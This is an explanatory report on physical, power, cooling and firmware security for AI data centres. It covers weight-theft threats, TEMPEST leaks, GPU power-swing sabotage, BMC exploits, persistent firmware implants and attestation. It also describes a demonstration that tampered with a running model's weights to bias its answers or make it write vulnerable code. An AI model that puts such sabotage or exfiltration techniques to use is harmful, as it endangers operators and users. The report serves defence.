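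Saltzer and Schroeder cared about design because security is a negative requirement. A system has to prevent every unauthorised use, including uses its builders never thought of. Ordinary operation does not reveal the gaps, because honest users do not try forbidden things. Saltzer and Schroeder held that an engineer learns almost nothing from testing sample cases, so somebody has to inspect the mechanism itself. Inspection was hopeless in most operating systems of the time, because the protective code was "thoroughly tangled" with a much larger body of other code.

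Two of the principles apply directly to AI clusters. "Complete mediation" means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. On a modern server, these checks would have to cover the management controller and direct memory access between machines, both of which bypass the operating system. "Least common mechanism" means minimising the machinery that all users share, because anything shared may carry information from one user to another. A cluster's networks are large-scale shared machinery, and a builder can divide them far more easily before anyone depends on them.

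But Saltzer and Schroeder did not present their principles as absolute rules, and the history they recount includes protections that engineers added to existing machines. MIT's CTSS offered only all-or-nothing sharing in 1961, then gained shared files with lists of permitted users in 1965. In 1967 the ADEPT system reproduced the US military's classification scheme in software on an IBM System/360. Engineers could add this software later because projects like these usually started from a computer with a privileged mode, a hardware feature that reserves certain operations for the supervising program.

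When hardware lacked a protection, users had to wait for it. IBM's System/360 appeared in 1964 with hardware that could stop one user from overwriting another's memory, but the ability to stop one user from reading another's memory did not become standard in IBM's architecture until 1970.

Looking back after almost thirty years, Karger and Schell (2002) recalled that a vulnerability assessment of Multics had found significant weaknesses, even though the system was more secure than its contemporaries. More seriously, the assessment showed that malicious software could subvert the protection mechanism. Engineers then added mandatory access controls, which are rules that individual users cannot relax. Karger and Schell say that the original emphasis on security greatly helped with this work, but that the result was fit only for a relatively benign environment. In their account, early design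 mainly made later improvements easier and did not make the first version secure.

Governments have since written the idea into their guidance. NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, which the SL5 draft builds on, has controls for putting security requirements into purchase contracts, obtaining a security architecture from developers along with the design, and protecting against tampering at every stage from research to disposal. In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency began a "secure by design" campaign, which urges software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security instead of leaving customers to add it.

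None of this specifies which walls the builder of an AI cluster should shield. More specific advice is coming. The agenda for a workshop on AI data centre security (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for a data centre standard. Anyone who starts building now has to make the most expensive choices before that advice is settled.

### Whether late fixes really cost many times more

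People who argue for early security often cite figures from software engineering. McConnell's *Upstream Decisions, Downstream Costs* repeats a finding by Barry Boehm and Philip Papaccio that correcting an early error late in a project costs 50 to 200 times as much as correcting it soon after it was made. Another popular version puts the cost of correcting an error at 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release.

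Almost no evidence supports the second set of figures. *Rubric*, a set of notes on the origins of such claims, traces them to 1981 course notes from an "IBM Systems Sciences Institute" and finds little evidence that the institute existed. Computer Things' *I ****ing hate Science* (2021) credits the investigation to Laurent Bossavit, who concluded that if the institute existed, it was an internal training programme and not a research body.

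Data also give little support to the broader claim that delay makes defects much harder to fix. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in what they believed was the largest study of the question. Developers had logged when defects were introduced and removed, and how long each fix took. If the claim were true, fix times should have risen from phase to phase.

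Menzies and colleagues found that software errors mostly did not take longer to fix when they were discovered later. An error in the requirements took a median of 13 minutes to resolve at the first review and 24 minutes in system testing, a difference that was not statistically significant. The one clear increase was threefold, for planning errors found when developers tested individual units of code. Even the slowest fixes showed nothing like a hundredfold rise.

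These results do not transfer easily to a data centre. The typical project had about six people and lasted two months, all the teams used the same disciplined method, and the records stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the old rule may still hold for what they call baseline architecture. They give the example of an aircraft carrier. The navy can keep revising the radar displays, but a bad early decision about the ship may be too expensive to change. In an AI data centre, the building and wiring are like the ship, and the monitoring software is like the radar displays.

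*Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) is the closest study to that situation. It covers systems that combine hardware and software, such as large spacecraft and military aircraft. If correcting a mistaken requirement costs 1 unit at the start, the study estimates that it costs 7 to 16 units during manufacture, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and from 29 to more than 1,500 in operation. It is plausible that costs rise at later stages, but the range for operation is too wide to be useful for budgeting, since its top is over fifty times its bottom. One of the three methods behind the figures used a hypothetical project. Menzies and colleagues accept that the study drew on five real NASA projects, but they found that only one of the nine earlier sources it cites in support was based on actual project data.

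A modest version of the claim has better support. After reviewing the research, Computer Things tentatively concludes that a few defects cost far more than the rest and that these tend to be design faults. It cites work by Dewayne Perry in which the slowest repairs, those taking six days or more, involved problems such as features that interfered with one another. Menzies and colleagues describe a million-line missile defence system where design changes took about twice the effort of changes to the finished code. The cost of later fixes rose only slowly, which Boehm credited to the team's early attention to architectural risks.

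Looking for mistakes early has drawbacks too. The Shape of Code's *increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) calls the claims of enormous increases "hand waving" and points out that people who will not read a requirements document may be willing to try out working software. Some faults only appear when the parts work together. The same blog does report a general upward trend in repair times, and the series that includes its *Time-to-fix when mistake discovered in a later project phase* (2020) dismisses only the outsized ratios.

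A builder should leave the hundredfold multiplier out of any business case, because none of these studies measured the retrofit of an AI cluster. A contractor's quotes for doing the job now and doing it later would be more useful than all of them. The argument for design-stage security has to rest on the specific reasons a wall, a chip or a contract is hard to change.

### The case for waiting

Owners replace AI hardware every few years, so they can add a missing chip feature at the next purchase, probably with better technology than was available at the start. This is a good reason not to delay a cluster for one missing feature. It does not apply to the building, which will outlast several generations of servers. Even for chips, the owner has to ask for the feature years ahead, and the model most worth stealing may arrive before the replacement hardware does.

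Early controls may also protect against the wrong thing, because a builder who pours concrete this year has to guess both who will attack and what the standard will require. The SL5 draft bases its rooms on ICD 705, the US government's standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Which parts of ICD 705 a builder needs depends on whether it fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, theft of research methods and misbehaving AI. Thiergart and colleagues add that SL5 may require an updated version of ICD 705 with additions for AI data centres, and nobody has written those additions yet.

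Technical assumptions can also go out of date. The draft's cap on outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than the results that have to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues say that other controls will be necessary if this stops being true. The cap would be less effective if models could do the same work with far fewer weights, or if a research programme produced enormous outputs. The builder has the most freedom at the start of a project, before it knows much about how people will use the cluster.

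Delay costs money even if every guess turns out to be right, because each extra month of construction is a month without a working cluster. The Task Force names competitive pressure and the speed of innovation as constraints on its work. A well-protected laboratory that opens late may have fallen so far behind its competitors that it has little worth stealing.

These objections are strongest against protections that are both expensive and specific, such as shielding built for one kind of eavesdropper. They barely apply to cheap, general protections such as asking a factory to keep a record of parts, which rarely causes delays and does not depend on assumptions about the attacker.

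### Building the option and using it later

If a builder follows the SL5 Task Force's plan of preparing early and activating within six months, the protections fall into three groups. Factory records, contract rights and early talks with chip makers are cheap but nearly impossible to get later, so nearly every large builder should get them early. Shielded rooms and separate cable routes are expensive and hard to add later, so the decision depends on how likely the builder is to need them. Decisions about keys, software lists and alarm settings can wait.

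A builder can install the expensive group of protections in stages. It can put up continuous walls, size the pipe openings for later filters, leave room for a second set of switches and make the floor strong enough for shielded racks, then run the space as an ordinary data hall. This allows the shielding to be added later without having to demolish part of the building first.

Some requirements cannot wait until SL5 is activated. Activation does not make a server trustworthy if it arrived three years earlier under an ordinary contract. The owner would have to inspect that hardware, replace it or keep it away from the weights. Purchasing therefore has to meet the higher standard from the beginning, even while daily work follows a lower one.

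The company also has to maintain the option, because unused equipment ages, trained staff leave and new software may depend on connections that the stricter level forbids. Activating the stricter level in one room as a trial would show whether six months is realistic.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a company is building a $10 billion cluster that it expects to use for five years. It could include the stronger rooms, cabling and hardware from the start for $300 million. Retrofitting them later would cost $800 million and leave the cluster idle for three months. Each idle month would cost about $167 million ($10 billion spread over 60 months), so the retrofit would cost about $1.3 billion in all.

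The company pays for early provision whether or not it turns out to need the protection, and pays for a retrofit only if it does. Early provision is the cheaper choice on average when the chance of needing it is greater than

300 ÷ (800 + 3 × 167) = 300 ÷ 1,301 ≈ 23%.

If the early work also delays the opening by a month, its cost rises to $467 million and the break-even chance to about 36%. The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the result.

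| Assumption | Early provision pays if the chance of needing it exceeds |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 23% |
| Early work delays opening by one month | 36% |
| The owner can retrofit in sections, with no idle time | 38% |
| One chance in three that early provision protects against the wrong thing | 35% |
| A month of the cluster's time is worth $500 million | 13% |
| A 5% chance of a $10 billion theft before the retrofit is complete | 17% |

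The $167 million covers only the cost of the equipment. A laboratory racing its rivals may value a month much more highly, which makes both a shutdown for a retrofit and a delayed opening worse. When early provision delays the opening by one month and a retrofit takes three, these effects nearly cancel out, and the break-even chance stays between about 33% and 38% whatever a month is worth. A company worried about delay should therefore put more effort into finding out how many months each route would take than into valuing its time.

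The theft row assumes that an attacker has a 5% chance of success between when the need arises and when the retrofit is finished. No one can estimate that chance well, but leaving it out would mean treating it as zero.

The company could also prepare partially, spending, say, $80 million now on wall construction, floor strength, spare cable routes and contract rights. Completing the work later would then cost $400 million plus one idle month, or $567 million in total. That is about $734 million less than it would cost without preparation, so preparing is worthwhile if the chance of needing the protection is above about 11%. Above about 39%, building everything at the start is cheaper.

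## Designing the site, the building, power and cooling

Most of that early money goes into the site and the building. Both have to allow for defences against the strongest attacker the company expects to face during the building's lifetime, even if the first cluster inside needs much less protection.

### Choosing the land

A data centre's location determines who can get close to the computers. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to consider "security in depth" when they pick a site. This might mean a fence, then a controlled building, then controlled areas around the most sensitive rooms, so that guards have several chances to notice an intruder. Extra land also keeps eavesdroppers at a distance. But at a remote site the police are far away too, so the owner may have to employ its own response force.

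Larger sites are harder to secure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (October 2026) puts the historical average for a data centre at about 100,000 square feet, or 9,300 square metres. The Stargate UAE campus was originally planned to cover ten square miles. A square site that size would need about 20 kilometres of fence.

Fences also do not stop attacks from the air, and drones hit data centres in two wars in 2026. In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third, in Bahrain, by landing nearby (Fortune, 2026). AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) cites internal reporting that one site lost 14 server racks. In September, AWS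 announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

AWS divides each region into availability zones so that one can take over when another has a fire or a power cut. Military strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at once, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this made the standard recovery plans fail. Most customers recovered by using backups or copying data they could still reach.

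In October, Ukrainian drones hit three sites belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, one Sberbank site and a server farm of the social network VKontakte. Payments, navigation and cloud services suffered lasting failures, and experts expect repairs to take months or years, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that the strikes knocked several parts of a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga offline.

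The damage to AI computing is less clear. The Yandex sites housed all three of the company's working supercomputers, but neither Yandex nor Sberbank had disclosed whether any supercomputer was damaged by the time of the Reuters report carried by KSL, *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. Sberbank reported no disruption, which some Russian commentators credited to better protection. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the Sberbank site as still under construction, which would explain the lack of disruption just as well.

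The rooms in the SL5 draft would not stop a drone. A builder's main defences are the choice of country and an encrypted copy of the work in a distant region, though each extra copy must also be guarded. Dividing the fire suppression system by hall is cheaper and would limit the water damage.

### Fences, cameras and doors

Ordinary mistakes probably weaken more perimeters than clever attackers do. The Security Industry Association (2025), a trade body, reports that designers often reuse specifications from other industries or older data centres. As a result, some facial-recognition cameras are mounted too high, at 18 feet (5.5 metres), and some number-plate readers are set at angles from which they cannot see a plate. Some builders put wiring points in the wrong place and pay for expensive rework. Sometimes the perimeter system does not work until after the data centre has gone live, so the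 owner relies on temporary measures while the most valuable equipment is arriving.

The association's members would benefit from more spending on security, but these faults are easy to check. A builder can require a test of every camera and alarm, in daylight and at night, before the first servers arrive.

The SL5 draft requires a vestibule with two interlocking doors at every entrance to a data centre's most sensitive areas, including the freight entrance. The inner door stays shut while the outer one is open, sensors detect a second person slipping through, and each visitor needs more than one proof of identity. A rack of 72 GPUs will not fit through a vestibule built for one person, so the architect has to design a much larger one for freight, with a floor that can support the rack's weight.

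### Red zones and black zones

The draft's building rules, based on the US intelligence standard ICD 705, divide a site into red and black zones, which can share a building. A red zone may store or process protected information, and any system with network access to that information must be in one. A black zone has no network path to that information.

A red zone's unbroken walls, floor and ceiling must also block sound, and it has no windows unless a safety code requires them. Sensors cover every way in and detect movement inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is lying open in the room, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved locked containers and nobody is there. These limits were designed for paper documents, but a running server cannot go into a safe, so a data hall seems to need the five-minute response. An intruder could still remove a storage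 drive in that time, so the drives also need encryption.

ICD 705 also relies on a government official to approve each room. In the draft's version, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager gives the approval. That is quicker, but it creates a conflict of interest, because the approver works for the company that wants the building open. A laboratory could reduce this conflict by hiring an outside inspector with the power to refuse approval.

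Commercial standards use a less strict form of zoning. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures — Part 6* (2024) assigns protection classes to the spaces in a data centre and sets levels of access control. A builder aiming for SL2 or SL3 could reasonably start with this standard and not apply ICD 705.

The draft requires hardened conduits with alarms for all traffic that leaves a weight enclave's red zone, including encrypted links between buildings. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic, but someone could still cut the cable, or attach a device and wait for a flaw in the encryption equipment. A builder can lay the conduit cheaply while the trenches are open, and should keep it away from routes that telephone and power crews visit.

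### How electromagnetic emissions leak data

Changing currents in a computer give off faint radio signals and cause small fluctuations on its power line. Someone with an antenna nearby, or a meter on the electricity supply, may be able to work out part of what the computer is doing. The US government calls protection against this TEMPEST.

In *Bit2Watt*, Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) demonstrated one such leak with a program that varied a GPU's workload. It switched the load 2,000 times a second to send a 1 and 200 times a second to send a 0, and an antenna close to the equipment picked up the signal. A 50-bit test message arrived without errors. Each bit took a hundredth of a second, so a terabyte of weights would take about 2,500 years to send this way, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than three seconds.

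The main reason to shield against this kind of leak is therefore to protect encryption keys, which would be very useful to a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights. The experiment required a hostile program on the GPU and an antenna at close range. It does not show how much an outsider could learn from the street, where the emissions of thousands of chips would overlap.

The draft responds with radio shielding around each red zone, dedicated power conditioning to block power-line analysis, and a ban on all wireless devices. The ban would cover wireless temperature sensors and technicians' radios as well as phones, so the builder would have to order wired equipment from the start. In a weight enclave, systems that process protected models also need shielded racks that meet a National Security Agency (NSA) specification.

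Shielding works only if the conductive layer is continuous across every seam, door, pipe and cable. Installers can test an empty room and fix any leaks, but in a running hall they would have to strip walls beside live racks, and every new cable hole can undo part of the work. The Foundation for American Innovation found that current data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient emissions controls outside classified sites, so contractors are unlikely to suggest shielding themselves.

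### Rules for rooms in halls of hundreds of megawatts

ICD 705 suits a room where a few people read secret documents. Its rules on walls, doors and alarms also work fairly well for a data hall, since both must keep intruders out. Soundproofing matters less in a hall too loud for conversation, but it is still useful in the offices where researchers discuss their methods.

The openings for power and cooling are a much bigger problem. A hall that draws 300 megawatts turns nearly all of it into heat. If water carries that heat away and warms by 10°C, about seven cubic metres of it have to cross the boundary in each direction every second. An ordinary secure room has a few small ducts to inspect, while this hall would have pipes wide enough for a person to fit inside, along with heavy power cables that all need filtering.

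Maintenance is also hard to reconcile with the rules. Hardware at the largest sites fails every day, and under the draft, outside technicians can enter a red zone only with an escort. The architect can reduce the number of visits by putting the pumps, chillers, transformers and batteries in a black zone, so that their mechanics never need to enter the red one. Technicians would still have to go in to deal with failed servers and leaking hoses inside the racks.

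All of this would be easier with a small red zone, which could be enough for a laboratory to store weights or run modest experiments. But a popular model runs on many thousands of GPUs, and each group of them holds its own copy of the weights, so most of the hall would be red. The draft does not settle whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, how strongly the shielded racks must block signals, or how far red zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression. The cost of applying these rules to a full-size hall will remain a guess until someone builds and tests one.

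### Power and cooling controllers as a route to sabotage

An attacker can stop a training run without touching a server by targeting the small computers that control pumps, chillers, valves and backup batteries. These computers are known as operational technology. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that they matter more once a builder has to consider attacks by capable states.

Liquid-cooled racks leave little time to react when cooling fails. Suppose a rack draws 120 kilowatts and 50 litres of water circulate through it. If the loop stops losing heat, the water warms by more than half a degree per second, or 20°C in about 35 seconds. The chips should slow down or switch themselves off before they are ruined, but the job they are running stops.

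Many of these controllers are poorly protected. Antipov (2026), in *Не нужно ломать сервер — хватит системы охлаждения. Найдено слабое место дата-центров*, reports that nearly 90 per cent of data centres' building management systems use protocols without encryption or authentication. The figure appears to come from Claroty, which sells protection for such equipment, so it may be too high. Udinmwen (2026), in *Flaws in UPS & HVAC systems could collapse an entire data center operation*, warns of flaws in backup power and cooling equipment.

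The clearest examples of real attacks on cooling controllers come from outside data centres. *US Agencies Urge Organizations to Harden Refrigeration Controllers* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November on attacks against fridges and freezers in European supermarkets and blood banks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that intruders could change temperatures and possibly cause fires, according to Climate Control News' *Refrigeration under cyber attack* (2026). The agency pointed to controllers that were unpatched or exposed to the internet. A data centre with the same weaknesses would be a more valuable target.

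Most of the remedies are old, and they are cheapest to adopt before the builder orders the equipment. The controllers should have their own network, with no route to the internet or to the servers. Suppliers often want permanent remote access for maintenance, which the operator should refuse in the contract or limit to supervised sessions. Simple mechanical or hard-wired cut-outs should enforce the safe limits for temperature and pressure, because an attacker cannot change a cut-out by sending a command. Staff also need a way to run the pumps by hand. NIST has published advice on securing these systems, announced in August in *NIST Releases Tips & Tactics for Building Automation & Control System Cybersecurity* (Stouffer, 2026).

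Cooling works better when the controllers receive chip temperature readings, which complete separation prevents. Hardware that lets information flow in only one direction can send these readings from the red zone to the cooling plant without opening a path back in. The readings still reveal something about the workload, so the builder should send averages over several seconds rather than a detailed trace.

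### Bit2Watt: sabotage through the electricity supply

Ji and colleagues built their emissions test as part of a study of a different danger. Without breaking into anything, a tenant could run programs that make many GPUs switch between heavy and light work at the same time. The power demand would then swing thousands of times a second, which could disturb the batteries, converters and local grid that supply the building. The tenant could use a special program or hide the switching inside ordinary training code, where it is harder to spot.

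The study combined real equipment with simulations, and the most alarming numbers all come from the simulations.

| What Ji and colleagues tested | Real or simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six GPU models, including the A100 | Real | Power swings at up to 6,000 per second |
| An 8-kilowatt test bench with six GPUs | Real | Voltage ripple inside the backup power unit rose from 0.45% to 2.82% |
| A 1-megawatt local grid with 1,000 hostile GPUs | Simulated | 46.8% current distortion and a damping ratio of −0.27 |
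| A European transmission network | Simulated | A disturbance to 2% of the load led to the loss of about 81% |

Current distortion measures how much of the current flows at frequencies other than the grid's own. Ji and colleagues cite an international guideline of 13 per cent. The damping ratio describes how quickly a disturbance dies away, and a negative value means the disturbance grows. The simulated distortion and damping figures both assume that 90 per cent of the local supply comes from sources such as solar panels, which connect through electronic inverters and lack the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators. With only 10 per cent from such sources, the simulated distortion was still 19.6 per cent.

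Several of the simulation's assumptions favour the attacker. All 1,000 GPUs switch at exactly the same moment, although Ji and colleagues calculate that typical timing errors of 100 microseconds would shrink the swing by about a fifth at 2,000 cycles per second. In the published formula, the GPUs' demand also falls to minus 150 kilowatts in each cycle, as if they were feeding power back into the grid, so the simulated swing may be larger than real GPUs could produce.

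On the physical test bench, the servers' own power supplies absorbed much of the fastest fluctuation. The backup power unit converted some of the rest into slower disturbances, which passed towards the grid. Ji and colleagues measured distortion there but no outage. Their test demonstrated the effect on a small scale, but nobody has shown that it can shut down a data centre or black out a continent.

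Size probably protects the largest sites from the full attack, because the hostile GPUs made up about a quarter of the simulated load and few tenants could rent a quarter of a 300-megawatt site. A single backup power unit that serves a few rows of racks is a more plausible target, because schedulers tend to place one customer's job on neighbouring servers. A private cluster is also at risk, since an intruder who altered the training code could produce the same swings in load.

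Ordinary monitoring would miss most of this, because the rack power meters in the study took only one reading per second, too few to follow thousands of swings. Sensors on the power line detected the attack much better. Ji and colleagues recommend batteries, supercapacitors and filters to absorb the fluctuations, along with checks for suspiciously synchronised work. Legitimate training jobs also make power demand jump, and Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA have jointly proposed energy storage in the racks to smooth it. A builder already buying that storage could ask the supplier to test it against fast, deliberate switching, and could have the scheduler limit the share of each backup unit's load that one tenant controls.

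## Buying servers and checking their firmware

The worst faults in a server may not show up in ordinary tests, because they can be in its firmware or on its circuit boards while it works normally. Each server arrives with firmware already installed on its motherboard, management controller (BMC), accelerators, network cards and drives. The laboratory buying the server did not write this firmware and usually cannot read its source code. Guo and Tomlinson count threats to firmware among the most significant that an AI data centre faces. Replacing the disks does not remove malicious firmware, because it is stored in separate memory chips on the boards.

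### What to put in the contract

The laboratory's contract should cover at least these points:

| Demand | What the wording should settle |
|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Each device rejects firmware that its maker has not signed, and also old signed versions with known flaws |
| Root of trust | Each server, accelerator and BMC has a hardware component that holds keys and starts the checks on everything else |
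| Reference measurements | The supplier provides the correct fingerprint of every firmware version with each release |
| Component list | The supplier names every significant chip, its maker and the firmware it runs |
| Early notice of flaws | The supplier warns the laboratory privately, within a fixed number of days |
| Lifetime support | Security updates continue for as long as the laboratory plans to run the hardware |

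Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to write similar security features into contracts as functional requirements, so that a chip without them does not meet the contract. Their list covers accelerators, while the SL5 draft refers to existing government frameworks for start-up checks on other components. A laboratory that copied only the accelerator clauses would have no requirements for the baseboard management controller (BMC), which can reprogram the whole server.

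A component list is most useful when someone announces a flaw. Several server makers may use the same BMC firmware under their own brands, and without a list the laboratory has to ask each supplier whether its servers are affected. A task force of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has published a framework for these lists, with consistent names for components and advice on what to include for each purpose, according to Energy Central. An inspector can also compare the board with the list, but the list relies on the supplier's word and would not include a deliberately hidden chip.

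Support clauses must also cover the supplier's own suppliers. If a specialist company writes the BMC firmware, a fix passes from that company to the server maker and then to the laboratory, and it can stall at either step. The laboratory should set a single deadline that covers both steps. The SL5 draft also calls for the laboratory to keep the source code, build scripts and tests for components it specially commissions, so that it can maintain those components if the developer stops doing so.

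### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

These checks all use hashing. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file produces a very different fingerprint, and if the function is sound, an attacker has no practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint.

Secure boot stops a device from running unsigned software. Before shipping, the maker hashes the firmware and signs the hash with a private key that it keeps secret. It also fixes the matching public key, or a hash of that key, permanently in the hardware. When the device starts:

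1. The root of trust runs a small program from memory that nobody can rewrite.
2. This program hashes the first piece of firmware and uses the public key to check the maker's signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and checks the next piece in the same way, until the operating system has loaded.
4. If a signature is wrong, the device stops or loads a recovery copy.

Typically, the server maker signs the motherboard's firmware and the operating system's supplier signs its kernel. With secure boot, the server checks these signatures itself, so an operator in another building learns nothing from the check. The operator can't rely on a successful start as evidence either, because a server also starts normally with secure boot switched off.

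Measured boot creates a record for the operator to examine. Each piece of software hashes the next one before running it, and sends the hash to a protected register, often in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. Software cannot overwrite the register. It can only add to it, by the rule

new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement).

The final value depends on every piece the server measured and on their order. A malicious third piece cannot erase the evidence, because the second piece recorded its hash before running it.

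Attestation then delivers the record to a verifier, a separate computer that the operator trusts:

1. The verifier sends the server a fresh random number.
2. The server's root of trust signs the random number together with the register values, using a private key that never leaves the hardware.
3. The verifier uses the maker's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine device.
4. It checks the signature and the random number, which stops an attacker from replaying last week's report.
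5. It compares the register values with the reference measurements.
6. If everything matches, it gives the server something it needs, such as access to the network or the key to its encrypted disk.

| | What the device hashes | Who signs | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Each piece of software before it runs | The company that released it | The previous piece, on the same device |
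| Measured boot | The same pieces | Nobody | Nobody yet |
| Attestation | The random number and the register values | The device's root of trust | The operator's or customer's verifier |

The sixth step is easy to leave out. If a failed check only adds a line to a log, the compromised server keeps running. Confidential computing also uses this step to let a customer withhold a decryption key until the hardware's identity has been verified.

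One server may produce several reports, since the accelerators, BMC and network cards can each have a root of trust. A verifier that collects only the main processor's report does not check those other components.

Reference measurements take the most daily work. A legitimate update to the network cards would make all 10,000 servers fail the firmware check until the laboratory approved the new value. If the supplier does not provide reference values, the laboratory can measure a server that it believes is clean. But if someone altered that server at the factory, its malicious firmware becomes the reference for all the others.

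### What attestation cannot show

A valid report shows which firmware a device loaded, but not whether that firmware is secure. If version 4.2 contains a flaw, every server running it still passes the check, and an attacker can use the flaw on all of them. The laboratory can use the reports to find which servers need the fix.

The code that checks signatures can be faulty. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes flaws that let malicious BMC firmware pass verification and stay in place. One of them came from an incomplete fix for an earlier flaw that NVIDIA had found. A contract that only promises a patch is therefore too weak, and the laboratory should ask for evidence that the supplier has tested the patch against the original attack. It should also prefer servers in which a separate chip checks the BMC's firmware, so that protection does not depend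 on a single program.

Firmware hashes also cannot detect extra hardware. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses all other protections. A report does not prove where the device is either, because an attacker could forward the verifier's request to a genuine server elsewhere and return its response. Recording each device's identity key at delivery and tying it to a rack position makes this attack harder.

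### Why the management controller needs its own network

The baseboard management controller (BMC) controls a server's start-up and firmware, and lets a remote administrator see the server's screen and use its keyboard. An intruder who takes over the BMC gets the same powers.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's attack researchers tested widely used BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI). Working from a copy of the firmware without its source code, they found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. Some of the flaws gave them the full list of users and passwords, and another let them run their own code before logging in. They also confirmed a weakness in the login process that had been public since 2013. The firmware lacked basic defences found in modern operating systems, which made the exploits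 easier to write.

The team then moved from the BMC to the server itself and took control of its operating system without any user's password. Secure boot was off on that machine, but the researchers showed that the BMC could have switched it off anyway by writing to the memory chip that stores the start-up settings. NVIDIA had little reason to exaggerate, since the flaws affected some of its own customers. The research dates from 2023 and AMI has patched the flaws, so a new server should include the fixes.

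Researchers are still finding new flaws in BMCs. In August 2026, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen in BMCs from makers including HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) described ways to bypass the login and gain higher privileges in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative. Published source code lets a laboratory inspect the firmware, but it does not guarantee that someone has found the flaws.

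The laboratory should therefore assume that an intruder who can reach a BMC may eventually control it. NVIDIA recommends putting BMCs on isolated management networks and never exposing them to the internet, but many operators don't follow this advice. The laboratory needs to plan for isolation before ordering servers, because some let the BMC share the main network port, which saves a cable but joins the two networks. Giving every server a dedicated port requires 10,000 extra cables and about 209 switches with 48 ports each. Installers can easily add these while wiring the racks, but adding them to a running cluster means reopening every rack and possibly finding space for the switches.

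Even with separate cables, an attacker who compromised one BMC on a flat management network could use it to attack the other 9,999. The switches should let each BMC connect only to a few management servers, which administrators reach through a closely guarded login.

### How an implant survives a change of tenant

A separate network does not protect the BMC from its own server, because the operating system can usually reach the BMC through an internal connection. A tenant who rents a bare-metal server controls that operating system. Guo and Tomlinson say attackers can reach the motherboard's start-up firmware in two ways, by renting a bare-metal server or by compromising the BMC.

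A malicious tenant could rent a server for a day and use a flaw to alter its firmware. The provider would then wipe the disks, reinstall the operating system and rent the server to a hospital, but the altered firmware would remain because it is stored on separate memory chips. When the hospital started the server, the altered firmware would run before the hospital's software.

The provider should restore all firmware from a trusted copy between tenants. This process must not rely on the BMC, because a compromised BMC could report a successful update without changing anything. A separate root of trust can compare the stored firmware with the reference measurements and rewrite it if they differ. The provider also has to delete any BMC accounts the previous tenant created and obtain a fresh attestation report before the next customer gets access.

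All of this takes time that nobody pays for and strains hardware that providers want to rent out by the hour. A provider can reduce the work by ordering servers whose BMC rejects commands from the operating system, or accepts only harmless ones such as reading a temperature. Tenants lose very little from this restriction.

### The demonstration by Eclypsium and NVIDIA

In October 2026, Eclypsium showed what an attacker could do to an AI model after taking over the hardware around it. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) names NVIDIA as its partner in the work. Eclypsium sells firmware security products that address this problem, and NVIDIA announced its own security platform at about the same time.

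The attack changed a model's weights while the model was running. In one test, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. A laboratory might worry more about a less noticeable change. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a small change could make a model write code with a specific security hole.

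Kalaycı (2026) explains in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* that the attacker in this demonstration must already control either the BMC or the DPU, a network card with its own processor, and that protective settings must be off. NVIDIA responded that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. Two independent hardware specialists reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible.

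NVIDIA's answer and Eclypsium's warning are compatible, since the protections work only on servers where they are switched on. NVIDIA's earlier BMC research also makes the assumed access more plausible, because it showed how an intruder could take over a BMC and then change a server's start-up settings. An attacker might be able to turn off the memory protections in the same way.

Ordinary attestation would probably miss the change to the weights. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium as explaining that a privileged component "can alter that state after the normal verification steps have completed". The SL5 draft calls for continuous attestation, which repeats the check while the server is running. This would catch altered firmware sooner, but attestation does not normally measure weights in memory, because they are data.

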